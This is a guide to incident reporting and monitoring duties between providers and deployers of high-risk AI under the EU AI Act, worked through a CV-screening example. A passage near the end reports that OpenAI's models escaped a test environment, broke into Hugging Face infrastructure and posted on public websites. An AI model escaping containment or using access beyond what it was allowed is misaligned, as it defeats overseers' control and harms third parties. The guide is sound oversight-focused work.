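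The provider can also run *fixed test cases* through the live system, such as the same 200 invented CVs every week, and check whether the recommendations change. These CVs never reach a recruiter, unlike the planted applications that test recruiters' attention. Because the inputs stay the same, a changed recommendation must come from the software or its settings. A screener built on a language model may give different answers to the same CV, so the provider should run each CV several times to learn how much variation is normal.

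Fixed cases detect only the errors that affect them. If an update breaks the screener's handling of one CV in 500, a random set of 200 CVs has about a 67 per cent chance of containing none of the affected CVs (0.998 to the power of 200). The provider can improve the odds of detection by including CVs with unusual qualifications, CVs with career breaks and CVs that triggered past faults. Standard Intelligence points out that fixed cases also cannot reveal that real applicants have changed.

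The guide describes fixed test cases as requiring no cooperation from the deployer, which is true if the provider hosts the system. An employer that runs the screener on its own servers must give the provider access. The provider should also test each employer's settings separately, because a test of the standard version would miss faults that those settings cause.

| Anomaly | Staff reports | Telemetry | Fixed test cases |
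|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden shift | Often missed if spread across many recruiters | Detected quickly | Detected only if the software or settings changed |
| Repeated error | Detected if someone compares cases | Usually missed | Detected if the set includes such a case |
| Difference between groups | Usually missed | Detected only if the data identify the groups | Detected with pairs of CVs that differ only in, say, the name |
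| Use outside the purpose | Detected if a colleague speaks up | Sometimes visible in unusual inputs | Missed |
| Near miss | Detected | Missed | Missed |

Fixed test cases are the cheapest of the three methods to set up, at least for a hosted system. Staff reports are the only reliable source of near misses. Telemetry is most useful where outputs can change quickly and delay is dangerous, as with a hospital's sepsis alerts.

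### Which anomalies the law requires someone to report

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

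Most anomalies fall outside this definition because they have not led to any of these harms. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents or malfunctions, and notes that the Act does not require anyone to report incidents that are not serious.

For a CV screener, the third item, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, matters most. The Act does not require the breach to be serious, but the draft guidance would limit reporting to breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. The law firm Freshfields reads this as excluding one-off or minor breaches (*EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025). The draft's examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. Guidance does not bind the courts, so a judge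 could decide that the Act covers smaller breaches too.

An employer that sees the screener reject three qualified women cannot tell whether this is a one-off or part of a large-scale breach. The provider can find out by checking what happened at other employers. The employer should therefore report the rejections to the provider without first deciding whether they amount to a serious incident.

The deployer's separate duty under Article 26 to report a risk and suspend use has a lower threshold, because it applies even if nobody has been harmed. A near miss cannot by itself be a serious incident, but it can be good evidence of a risk and trigger this duty.

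The draft would also exclude harm caused by wrong or unexpected use, unless the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights obligations, so if an AI medical device contributed to a patient's death, the manufacturer would normally report the death under device law.

The Commission does not appear to have finalised the guidance since its consultation closed on 7 November 2025, and parts of the draft are unfinished. For example, its list of circumstances where a deployer may treat the provider as unreachable contains one item and a placeholder. Latvijas Banka says the reporting duty applies from December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I products, which adds some support to the view that Article 73 has little practical effect before then.

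### The escalation procedure

The two organisations should agree on a procedure before they need it. The table gives one that would suit the CV screener.

| Step | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | The employee who notices the anomaly | Same day |
| 2. Triage | The deployer's oversight lead | 4 hours if someone may have suffered harm, otherwise 2 working days |
| 3. Inform the other side | The oversight lead, or the provider's monitoring lead if the provider noticed first | 24 hours for a possible serious incident or risk, otherwise 5 working days |
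| 4. Decide on suspension | A named senior manager at the deployer | Same day that triage finds a possible risk |
| 5. Investigate | The provider, with the deployer's help | Start within 1 working day (at once for a serious incident), first findings within 10 |
| 6. Notify the authority | The provider for serious incidents; the deployer also has its own duty | 2, 10 or 15 days at most for the provider; within 24 hours for the deployer |
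| 7. Correct | The provider, or the deployer for its own settings | Immediately if the system breaches the Act, otherwise by an agreed date |
| 8. Tell all deployers | The provider | 24 hours after finding that others may be affected |

Only some of these deadlines have a legal basis. The provider's limits in step 6 come from Article 73, and the duty to correct a non-compliant system immediately comes from Article 20. Article 26 requires deployers to report serious incidents "immediately", which the Commission interprets in its draft as within 24 hours. Standard Intelligence suggests the triage times for providers handling incoming reports, but a deployer can use them too. The remaining deadlines are reasonable starting points that the two sides can adjust, since a hospital would need to move faster than an employer.

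The steps can overlap. Suppose that at 10 a.m. a recruiter notices that the screener has rejected all 12 applicants who attended a girls' school, several of them well qualified. She records the applications, the screener's version and the time. By 2 p.m. the same day, the oversight lead has concluded that this may be sex discrimination, informed the provider and the authority, and asked the responsible manager to suspend the screener.

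The provider checks its fixed test cases and finds that the version released the previous week treats boys' schools as a sign of achievement but girls' schools as irrelevant to the job. It then finds similar rejections at 22 employers in four countries. The employer could see only a local problem, which would have given the provider up to 15 days to report. But the provider must report a serious incident to the authorities within two days if it is also a *widespread infringement*, broadly a breach that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries. The two-day limit also applies to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and the limit for deaths is ten days.

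These are maximum periods, and the provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or that there is a reasonable likelihood it did. Under Article 73, the maximum period runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. It is unclear in which cases the deployer's awareness starts the period, so a cautious provider would count from Monday at 10 a.m. If the employer had waited a week to inform the provider, the two days would already have passed. A provider that lacks some of the facts can submit an incomplete report and complete it later.

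The provider may want to restore the previous version that same evening, but Article 73 prohibits it from altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, unless it tells the authorities first. The draft's examples of such changes include software updates, overwritten training data and modified logs. The provider should therefore save a copy of the faulty version and its logs, tell the authorities what it intends to do, and then restore the old version. It does not need their permission. The employer can stop using the screener at once, since this does not alter the system.

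The provider normally reports to the authority in each country where the incident occurred. Under the July 2026 amendment, a provider that also developed the general-purpose model inside its hiring tool reports to the Commission's AI Office instead. The AI Office must pass the information to the authority in the provider's country. If the employer is in a different country, its national authority may first learn of the incident from the employer's own report.

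Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must bring it into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and must inform deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes, together with the deployer that reported it where there is one, and inform the authorities. These duties concern the system, so the article does not clearly require anyone to reconsider applicants who have already been rejected. The provider should therefore tell all deployers which version and dates are affected, and ask employers to recheck those decisions before deleting the logs.

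### Suspending and restarting the system

An employer can stop using a CV screener by closing it, but staff may not know who is allowed to order this. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. For informational, economic and societal harms, people more often lacked the legal or institutional power to stop the system than the technical means. Two language models classified the incidents, so the exact share is less certain than the general pattern. Of the 40 laws and other governance instruments Perez also examined, seven contained binding requirements on stopping AI, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume.

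The deployer should name one manager who can suspend the system, and a deputy. Standard Intelligence advises providers to list observable reasons for suspension in the instructions for use, including signs of systematic bias, error rates above a set threshold, use outside the intended purpose and a sudden change in outputs. A sudden change in outputs is too broad to justify suspension by itself. For example, when an employer uses a system to screen job applicants, a new job advertisement can change the outputs. The provider could first run a fixed set of test cases, which takes minutes, and the employer could suspend use if the results have changed.

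Suspending a system also has drawbacks. If a recruiter needs five minutes to read a CV, reviewing 2,000 by hand takes about 167 hours. A hospital that switches off a sepsis model may miss patients whom the model would have caught. Each deployer needs a fallback that it can start the same day, or its manager will be tempted to explain away the anomaly.

For less serious anomalies, the employer could keep the ranking but disable recommendations to reject. This would probably not satisfy Article 26 once the employer has reason to think there is a risk, because the article requires the employer to suspend the system and mentions no partial alternative. Before the system is restarted, the provider should show that the corrected version passes the fixed cases, including new ones based on the fault. The employer should then check a sample of real applications, and the manager who ordered the suspension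 should approve the restart.

### What providers should tell deployers

Deployers need information from the provider to recognise anomalies. An employer whose override rate jumps in March will interpret the jump differently if it knows the provider installed a new version on 1 March. The provider should notify employers of a planned update at least ten working days ahead, and of an urgent correction no later than its release.

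The provider may itself learn too little about changes to the general-purpose model on which it built the screener. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how nine providers of such models, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, disclose changes made after release. A *silent update* is a change that materially affects the system's behaviour and that the model's provider does not publicly disclose. The study scored what companies disclose and did not try to count silent updates, which outsiders usually cannot observe directly.

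Eight of the nine providers published a log of changes, but these logs covered new models and prices more consistently than changes in the behaviour of existing ones. Four providers documented behaviour changes for particular versions according to the paper's text, but three according to its score. Only two marked changes relevant to safety. None gave outsiders a way to check that the model they were using was the one described in the published safety tests. On average the providers earned 44 per cent of the available points. One researcher assigned the scores, and a co-author then checked the evidence for them.

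A model can change while its name stays the same. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented DeepSeek releases in 19 months. A CV screener that called the model by this name could have started giving different recommendations even though the screener's provider had not changed its code. All nine companies offer dated or numbered versions, so the provider should use one of those where possible and run its fixed test cases regularly. The provider should also read the model's terms of service, because six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking or competing uses in ways that may discourage independent testing.

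Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so customers can check that they are using the version they tested. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that the lack of such checks elsewhere does not seem to be due to a basic technical limit.

They also propose that companies disclose changes to the components around a model, such as its standing instructions, content filters and access to other tools, even if the model stays the same. A similar rule would work well for the CV screener. Its provider should announce any change to the model, the program that reads CVs, the prompts or the default cut-off score. So that recruiters know what to check, each notice should state how many results changed on a fixed set of tests and in what way, for example that six of 200 recommendations changed and five of the six involved foreign degrees.

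Deployers also need a current list of known faults, with the versions affected and any workaround. Under the July 2026 amendment, a company that turns another provider's system into its own high-risk system is generally entitled to information about "known limitations and failure modes". But an employer that uses a high-risk system as sold must rely on the instructions for use and on Article 20, neither of which clearly entitles it to a list of faults that is kept up to date.

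### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office's Horizon scandal, though it did not involve AI, shows what can happen when a supplier's knowledge of faults does not reach the people who need it. Fujitsu supplied Horizon, the accounting system that Post Office branches used from around 2000. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's data.

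Fujitsu's support staff kept a Known Error Log, which described faults and how to deal with them. Subpostmasters could not consult it, and many later recalled the Post Office's helpline telling them that nobody else had their problem. In its 2019 judgment in *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. One of them, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, existed from 2000 until 2006. A Fujitsu specialist wrote in an internal message in 2006 that the problem had been around for years and affected several branches most weeks.

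Fujitsu did tell the Post Office about some faults. In 2010 staff from both organisations discussed a bug that could make a branch's accounts appear to balance when they did not. According to the meeting notes, wider knowledge of the bug could reduce branches' confidence in Horizon and affect court cases in which subpostmasters disputed its data. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original system could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless maintained that the system's data were accurate.

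Requiring the supplier to inform its customer would have solved only part of the problem, because the customer also had reasons to keep quiet. Fault notices for a high-risk AI system should therefore go to the staff who use the system and those who decide complaints, as well as to the deployer's management. A recruiter handling an appeal can then check whether a known fault affected the applicant.

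### Why reports still fail to arrive

Even with a written procedure, each side may wait for the other. An employer may assume that the provider has already seen the problem in its telemetry, while the provider assumes that an employer with a real problem would call. Whoever notices an anomaly first should report it, even if the other side probably knows. The recipient should acknowledge the report within one working day and later explain what it found. Standard Intelligence warns that deployers who hear nothing back become less willing to report again.

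Under the Commission's draft, if a provider does not answer within 24 hours about a serious incident, the deployer can treat it as unreachable and must then take over the provider's duties, including the report to the authority. This is a partial solution, because an employer would find it difficult to investigate software it cannot inspect. The employer should have an emergency contact at the provider who answers at weekends.

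Fear of liability can also delay a report, as lawyers on either side may want to establish the cause before anyone puts a fault in writing. The first notice should therefore state only what staff observed, when, and in which version, without assigning cause or blame. Lawyers can review it, but their review should not extend the deadline. A late notice may itself increase liability if more people are harmed in the meantime.

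Finally, an anomaly that falls below the legal threshold may go no further than the person who noticed it. In 2026, OpenAI treated events on either side of that threshold differently. In July its models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and to the EU's AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). A group of its agents had also posted messages on several public websites, including a dormant German wiki. OpenAI officials knew about the posts for weeks before the company confirmed a press report about them in September. Hennis (2026) argues in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that the wiki posts caused none of the harms in the Act's definition, and that the law therefore would not have required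 a report.

Hennis also writes that a deployer must inform its provider only of serious incidents, overlooking the separate duty in Article 26 to report risks. That duty would cover some high-risk systems' near misses, but many useful reports would still fall below both thresholds. For example, the screener's failure to recognise military experience might never become a serious incident or a clear risk to fundamental rights, yet it could deny qualified applicants an interview at all 30 employers. The employer should send every anomaly on the agreed list to the provider, and use the legal categories only to decide how quickly to send it and whether to also inform the authority.

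## Putting together the minimum report

A deployer can send its override, complaint and anomaly figures to the provider in one short report. No law prescribes the report's contents, so the list below is a proposal. It includes a field only if, without it, the provider would misread the other figures or miss a whole kind of error.

### One employer's report for March

The employer in the CV-screening example might fill in the report like this:

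| Field | The employer's entry | Why the provider needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Decisions made from 1 to 31 March | To compare months and employers |
| Version and configuration | Version 4.2 all month; cut-off score 60; setting that favours unbroken employment turned on | A change in either can alter every other figure |
| Recommendations | 1,400 to reject, 600 to advance; recruiters reviewed all 2,000 individually and confirmed none in bulk | To calculate rates |
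| Overrides | 70 from reject to advance, 14 from advance to reject | To see where recruiters disagree with the screener |
| Complaints | 4 about 2,000 decisions made in December (1 system, 1 policy, 1 both, 1 staff decision); all closed, 2 upheld | To learn of errors that recruiters accepted |
| Anomalies | Repeated error: 1, reported 12 March. Near miss: 1, reported 20 March. Difference between groups: unknown | To check that urgent notices arrived |
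| Changes in use | Used for warehouse jobs since 10 March | To avoid blaming the software for a change at the employer |
| Nothing to report | Sudden shifts; use outside the intended purpose | To distinguish a zero from a blank |

The version number is not enough, because the employer's settings also affect the results. If the employer raised the cut-off score from 60 to 70 on 16 March, the screener would recommend more rejections and recruiters would probably overrule more of them. The employer should then split the month at that date and report each part separately. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which classifies common failures to meet the AI Act's technical requirements, treats logs that nobody can trace to a system version as a separate defect from logs with missing entries.

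The complaints in the March report concern December because the employer waits 90 days for late complaints to arrive. The employer should still report any complaint that suggests a software fault to the provider at once, as an anomaly.

The last field matters because people leave boxes empty for different reasons. This employer looked for sudden shifts and found none, but it never compared groups of applicants. If it had left both boxes blank, the provider could not have told which check had been done. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people who report an AI incident mark uncertain entries as known, estimated or unknown. The same labels work well in a monthly report.

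The list leaves out review times, reasons for overrides and the later outcomes of decisions. These are useful but take more work to collect, and the provider can request them when one of the basic figures looks wrong.

### Published proposals and official templates

The closest published list is in Standard Intelligence's guide, which recommends that deployers send a monthly package. The package covers how many times the system ran, error rates, override and escalation rates, average review times, a summary of anomalies and complaints, and confirmation that the deployer is using the system for its intended purpose. This is a vendor's advice and has no official standing. Employers would also find it hard to report error rates, unless these refer to technical failures such as crashes, because they don't know which recommendations were wrong. The package does not include the system's configuration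 or the direction of overrides.

Existing official templates serve other purposes. The European Commission's September 2025 draft template is for reporting serious incidents to authorities, and the questionnaire the AI Office must write is for the fundamental rights assessment. The optional template for the provider's monitoring plan could suggest figures for deployers to send, but the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* does not require it to.

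The European quality management standard does not appear to supply a list either. The summary in BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) mentions supply chains, post-market monitoring and serious incidents, but no set of figures for deployers to send. The standards on logging and human oversight are still drafts, according to a list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The logging draft went out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives its publication date as May 2027. If the final version requires systems to log what staff decided, software could fill in the override figures.

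The lack of a common format is a widely recognised problem. The US standards agency NIST (2026) held workshops on monitoring AI after release with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants said there were no standards to monitor against and it was often unclear what to measure. One asked what information should pass up and down the chain between developers and users, and under what circumstances.

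Sidhu and colleagues also call the lack of standardised requirements a significant gap, and offer their own template. It describes one incident at a time, so it does not record how often the deployer used the system. A provider that received five completed forms could not tell whether the five incidents had occurred in 500 uses or in 50,000.

Another approach is to collect reports from affected persons directly. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of a non-profit organisation that gathers reports from a bank's loan applicants and discovers that the bank disproportionately refuses financially healthy Black applicants. According to the paper, no public system of this kind is known to be in mainstream use for AI. Such a system could reach people who don't trust the deployer with a complaint. But applicants cannot know how many decisions the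 bank made or how often its staff overrode the system, so the provider would still need the deployer's report.

### How often to report

NIST lists the best monitoring interval as an open question. A reasonable way to choose one is to work out how long the deployer needs to collect a meaningful number of events, and then how much harm could occur in that time.

Ten events are about the fewest that can reveal a doubling. Suppose a deployer normally has ten overrides in a reporting period. Chance alone would produce 17 or more in only about one period in 37. If the true rate doubled, the deployer would see 17 or more about 78 per cent of the time. The time needed is therefore

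> Months needed = 10 ÷ (uses per month × usual rate of the event)

Smaller changes take more events to detect. To have a similar chance of noticing a 50% rise, the deployer would need a period in which it normally has about 37 events.

The CV-screening employer has 84 overrides a month, enough for a monthly figure to be informative. It gets only four complaints a month, so it takes two and a half months to reach ten. It can send both figures monthly, but should base the complaint alert threshold on a quarterly total.

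The interval may need to be shorter because of the possible harm. For example, a benefits office might use an AI system 50,000 times a month to recommend whether to stop a payment, while a hospital might use a tool 50 times a month to recommend doses of a dangerous drug.

| | Hospital dosing tool | Benefits system |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per month | 50 | 50,000 |
| Usual override rate | 10% | 2% |
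| Usual overrides per month | 5 | 1,000 |
| Normal monthly variation in the rate | 4–18% | 1.9–2.1% |
| Send figures | Quarterly | Weekly |
| Alert on overrides | Fewer than 8 or more than 22 in a quarter | Below 1.5% or above 2.5% in a week |
| Review individually | Every override and possible error | A random sample |

If a faulty update made 1 per cent of the benefits system's recommendations wrong and staff accepted them, about 17 people a day would lose money. With a monthly report that takes ten days to prepare, a fault on the first of the month could affect about 670 people before the provider saw any figures. A weekly report that takes two days would reduce this to about 150. Because staff accepted the wrong recommendations, the override rate might not change, so the office also needs an alert based on the share of recommendations to stop a payment.

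At the hospital, a single wrong dose could kill someone, so staff should report every possible dosing error immediately rather than on a schedule. A typical month has five overrides, so a pharmacist can also review them all, and will learn more from them than from the override rate. If the true rate doubled to 20 per cent, the monthly figure would still fall within its normal range nearly half the time, whereas a quarterly total would reveal the change more than nine times in ten.

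The benefits office, by contrast, has so much data that a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent in a month would be outside normal variation, even if a group of new employees were the only cause. Its thresholds should therefore be based on how large a change would matter. Chance would almost never push the weekly rate below 1.5 or above 2.5 per cent.

A report of no errors is also stronger evidence when the system is used more often. If staff find no errors in n uses, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. For the hospital, that limit is 6 per cent after a month without errors and 0.5 per cent after a full year. For the benefits office, it is 0.006 per cent after one month. These limits assume that staff would have noticed any error.

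Some events call for a report outside the regular schedule. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, includes a clinical example with reviews every week or month, and also after incidents, sudden shifts in performance or updates. The CV-screening employer could likewise send a short extra report on the first 500 recommendations from each new version.

Sidhu and colleagues recommend resetting alert thresholds regularly, such as monthly or quarterly, and after major changes. But frequent resetting can hide a slow decline. If the employer's override rate fell by a twentieth every month, it would drop from 4.2 to 2.3 per cent within a year, yet no month would look unusual compared with the one before. The provider should therefore also compare each figure with a fixed baseline from when the version was new.

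### Data that identify people

The minimum report consists mostly of counts, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not cover counts that identify nobody. But it covers much of the evidence a provider may want next, such as a CV linked to an anomaly. The employer needs a lawful basis for sending a CV and may send only what the investigation requires. Deleting the applicant's name does not make the CV anonymous, because a list of past employers and dates can identify one person.

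An invented CV often avoids the problem. After the complaint about the Romanian degree, a recruiter could write a CV for a fictional applicant with the same degree, confirm that the screener makes the same mistake, and send it to the provider. This fails if the fault depends on something nobody has noticed, such as the layout of the original file. The employer might then let the provider's engineer inspect the original on the employer's computer. That is still a disclosure under the GDPR, but the provider does not keep a copy.

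The rules are stricter for the GDPR's *special categories* of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Union added in July 2026, lets deployers use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. They may not send the data to other parties or give them access to it. An employer that records applicants' ethnicity for this purpose therefore cannot send the records to the provider, even if the provider needs them to correct the screener. The employer must delete the records once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Sex is not a special category, so comparing men and women requires only an ordinary lawful basis.

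Article 4a does not mention statistics calculated from the data. A statement that the screener advanced 30 per cent of one large ethnic group and 24 per cent of another identifies nobody, so the employer can probably send it, though the article is too new for a court to have confirmed this. The provider could supply a small program that compares the groups on the employer's computers and produces only totals. If the provider hosts the screener, the employer should keep the ethnicity data elsewhere, since storing them on the provider's servers might count as giving another party access.

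Totals can still reveal individual results when a group is small. Suppose 240 people apply for a job and the screener advances 60. The employer reports that it advanced 40 of 150 applicants in one ethnic group and 20 of 87 in another, and leaves out the third group because it is small. Anyone can subtract and find that the third group had three applicants, all of whom the screener rejected. To prevent this, the employer would have to combine the third group with another or withhold a second figure.

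A rule against reporting groups of fewer than, say, ten people protects applicants but makes discrimination against small minorities harder to find. A longer reporting period helps, because a group with three applicants a month has 36 in a year. The employer could report the comparison for that group annually.

### Overrides by individual recruiters

Employers will often be able to count each recruiter's overrides. Driouich and colleagues say a log should record the operator's identity, although Article 12 does not expressly require this for most systems. Sending counts for individual recruiters to the provider, or even collecting them, can conflict with rules on monitoring employees.

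Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be subject to it, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. It is unclear whether this covers recruiters, since the screener assesses applicants rather than the recruiters who use it. National law may go further. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 2 of the Act expressly permits laws and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers. In Germany, the Works Constitution Act gives works councils, which employees elect to represent them, a right of co-determination over technical equipment for monitoring staff. German courts apply this to any equipment capable of such monitoring, so an employer there should expect to need the works council's agreement before it logs which recruiter made each override.

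The minimum report avoids most of this conflict by giving one total for the whole team. But the total can mislead the provider. Suppose one of eight recruiters made 49 of the 84 overrides and the others made five each. The provider might search the software for a fault when in fact one recruiter has misunderstood the scores, or has noticed something the other seven missed. The employer could look into this itself, under rules agreed with its staff, and tell the provider only that most of the overrides came from one person.

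If a company has only one recruiter, reporting totals does not protect that person, because every figure describes their work. The company should promise in writing not to use the figures to judge the recruiter's performance. Otherwise the recruiter has a reason to stop overriding the screener, and the figures will become useless as well as unfair to the recruiter.

### Trade secrets

The employer may have commercial reasons to send less detail. If the provider also supplies competitors, a breakdown of recommendations by occupation could show it that the employer is hiring battery engineers. A total of 2,000 recommendations reveals little, so the employer can report only the total and add the occupation when it reports an anomaly.

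This also makes some faults harder to detect. If overrides for nursing jobs tripled from 4 to 12 in a month, the employer's total would rise only from 84 to 92, which is well within normal variation. NIST cites researchers who call this a trade-off between privacy and granularity. The best compromise is probably to send totals routinely and agree in advance on when the provider can ask for more detail.

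### Small deployers

A company that screens 100 applicants a month may reasonably object to filling in the same form as one that screens thousands. Participants in NIST's workshops named administrative burden as a barrier to monitoring. The July 2026 amendment gives smaller companies some relief, such as simpler technical documentation and quality management in proportion to their size, but this mainly benefits providers. Article 26 has no exception for small deployers.

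Exempting small employers from the minimum report would lose more information than their size suggests. Suppose 20 of the provider's 30 customers were small employers with 100 recommendations a month each, and the other ten had 2,000 each. The small employers would account for only 9 per cent of the recommendations but two thirds of the workplaces where an unusual setting or type of job might expose a fault. An applicant wrongly rejected by a small employer also loses as much as one wrongly rejected by a large employer.

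The provider can remove most of the work by building one export function that counts recommendations and overrides automatically, so that each customer doesn't need its own spreadsheet. A small employer would then enter only complaints, anomalies and changes in use, which might take half an hour. Standard Intelligence also prefers automatic collection, and describes manual reports as fragile and slow. Automatic counts still depend on recruiters entering their decisions in the screener.

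All deployers of the same product should therefore report the same fields, but small deployers should report less often. The employer with 100 recommendations a month would have about four overrides, so a quarterly report would suit it better than a monthly one. It should still report anomalies immediately.

The case for uniform reports is much weaker across different products. A sepsis model raises alerts, so its report needs a count of the patients it missed, which has no equivalent in a CV screener's report. NIST's participants similarly said that differences between uses prevented them from building common monitoring tools. The eight headings can stay the same, but each provider has to define what its deployers count under them.

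Even a short form can produce bad data if the person filling it in has no time to check. A small employer that has never compared groups of applicants may enter zero because that looks more competent than "unknown". The provider should accept "unknown" without penalty and offer to help with the missing check, since a false zero would lead it to believe someone had already done the check.

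## Writing the reporting duties into contracts

The AI Act probably does not require deployers to report routine figures, and it may never cover some older systems, so no deployer has to send the minimum report until it agrees to do so. A contract can create that duty now, and it lets the provider demand a missing report without waiting for an authority to act.

A contract cannot remove duties that the law imposes. Once Article 26 applies, for example, an employer must report a risk and suspend use even if it has promised the provider confidentiality or a minimum monthly fee.

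### Which way information flows in existing templates

Most available templates help a buyer get information from its supplier but do little for a provider that needs information from its customers.

The most detailed example for high-risk systems is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document for public bodies that does not represent an official position. The supplier must hand over technical documentation and instructions for use, keep the logs it controls, correct a system that breaches the clauses and tell the buyer it has done so. The buyer's one duty to provide information, in article 2.11, is to supply what the supplier asks for and reasonably needs to manage risks, unless it is confidential. The supplier therefore has to know what to ask for, and a buyer could withhold its override figures by classifying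 them as confidential.

The clauses also require the supplier to evaluate risks using post-market monitoring data, but they do not specify where the data will come from. Their list of quality management system requirements closely follows Article 17 of the AI Act but omits post-market monitoring.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to EU banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires some terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. Under Article 30, the contract must describe the service and its expected performance, and the supplier must help when an incident affects the service. If the service supports a critical or important function, the supplier must also report developments that could materially affect its performance, and accept audits. Article 30 does not require a bank to tell the supplier how the service performs in use.

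The main US guidance for federal agencies buying AI is memorandum M-25-22, which replaced a Biden-era memorandum in April 2025, according to the OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026). It applies to solicitations issued after 1 October 2025, and agencies are expected to determine at the outset whether a purchase involves "high-impact" AI, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains. Centre Law Group's *Current OMB Requirements for Federal AI Use and Procurement* lists the contract terms agencies must adopt, including rights to test a system before the award, monitoring afterwards and clauses on data ownership.

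The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, has since issued a clause on large language models. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause applies when the government buys AI and was due to take effect on 19 October 2026, although contracting officers could use it immediately. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes outputs less accurate.

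Local governments can use the vendor agreement of the GovAI Coalition, a network of American public agencies that San José started in 2023. This agreement, too, mainly covers what the vendor must disclose and do.

| Template | Provider to deployer | Deployer to provider |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission model clauses | Documentation, corrections, and logs at the end of the contract or (optionally) in real time | Non-confidential information, on request |
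| DORA, Article 30 | Performance levels, help with incidents, developments that could affect the service | No duty |
| M-25-22 | Whatever the agency requires for testing and monitoring | No duty |
| GSA clause | Harmful changes, within seven days | No regular report |
| GovAI Coalition agreement | Information about the system | No regular report |

A provider and deployer can start from any of these templates, but they will have to write the deployer's reporting clause themselves.

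### The data, the format and the deadline

For the CV screener, the central clause could be short:

> By the tenth working day of each month, the Customer sends the Supplier the figures listed in Schedule 1 for the previous month, including zeros and any field marked "unknown".

A contract can set a fixed list of what to report or a general duty to supply "all relevant information". A general duty covers faults that nobody foresaw, but the two sides may never agree on whether the employer has breached it. A fixed list is easier to enforce but becomes outdated as the product changes. It is best to use a fixed list for the monthly figures and add a duty to answer reasonable questions during an investigation within a set time, such as five working days.

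The contracts also need a rule for changing the list in Schedule 1. A provider that can rewrite it alone can demand any data it likes, but if every change requires 30 signatures, correcting one definition could take months. The contracts could let the provider delete a field or clarify a definition on 30 days' notice, but require the employer's consent to add a field. The employer should have to give a reason for refusing, such as cost or data protection.

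The format clause should state who builds the export function. If the provider has promised to build it and it does not work, the employer's reporting deadline should not start until it does. Otherwise the employer could be in breach because of a fault in the software it is reporting on.

For urgent notices, the contract must specify when the deadline starts to run. "Within 24 hours of discovery" could mean 24 hours after a recruiter notices an anomaly or 24 hours after the oversight lead has assessed it. Under the second reading, an oversight lead who goes on holiday could delay the notice by two weeks. It is safer to count the 24 hours from when any employee records the anomaly and give the oversight lead a separate deadline for assessing it.

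Some reporting duties have to continue after the contract ends. If an employer stops using the screener on 31 March, complaints about its March decisions may arrive until the end of June. The provider will still need those complaints if other customers use the same version. A clause requiring one last complaint report in July would be enough.

### What the provider must do in return

In exchange for the figures, the contract should require the provider to acknowledge anomaly reports, explain what it found, announce updates and keep a list of known faults, within the times suggested earlier for escalation.

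The main choice is which changes the provider must announce. Under the GSA clause, the contractor reports a change only if it materially worsens the system, so the contractor has to judge its own update. Suppose an update makes the CV screener better at reading engineers' CVs and worse at reading nurses'. If overall accuracy stays the same, the provider might conclude in good faith that it has nothing to report. The European Commission's clauses require new instructions for use at least with every substantial modification, so a supplier could make many smaller changes without updating the instructions.

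A better clause would require notice of every change, along with the test results described earlier. Employers would receive more notices, most of them unimportant, but they could use the number of changed recommendations to decide which notices to read closely.

### Audit and confidentiality

Each side may want to check what the other tells it. Under the European Commission's model clauses, the public body can audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification. The supplier must answer questions, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. The public body pays the auditor. It also pays a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, unless the audit finds that the supplier broke the clauses. A small town council may never use this right because it cannot afford an audit.

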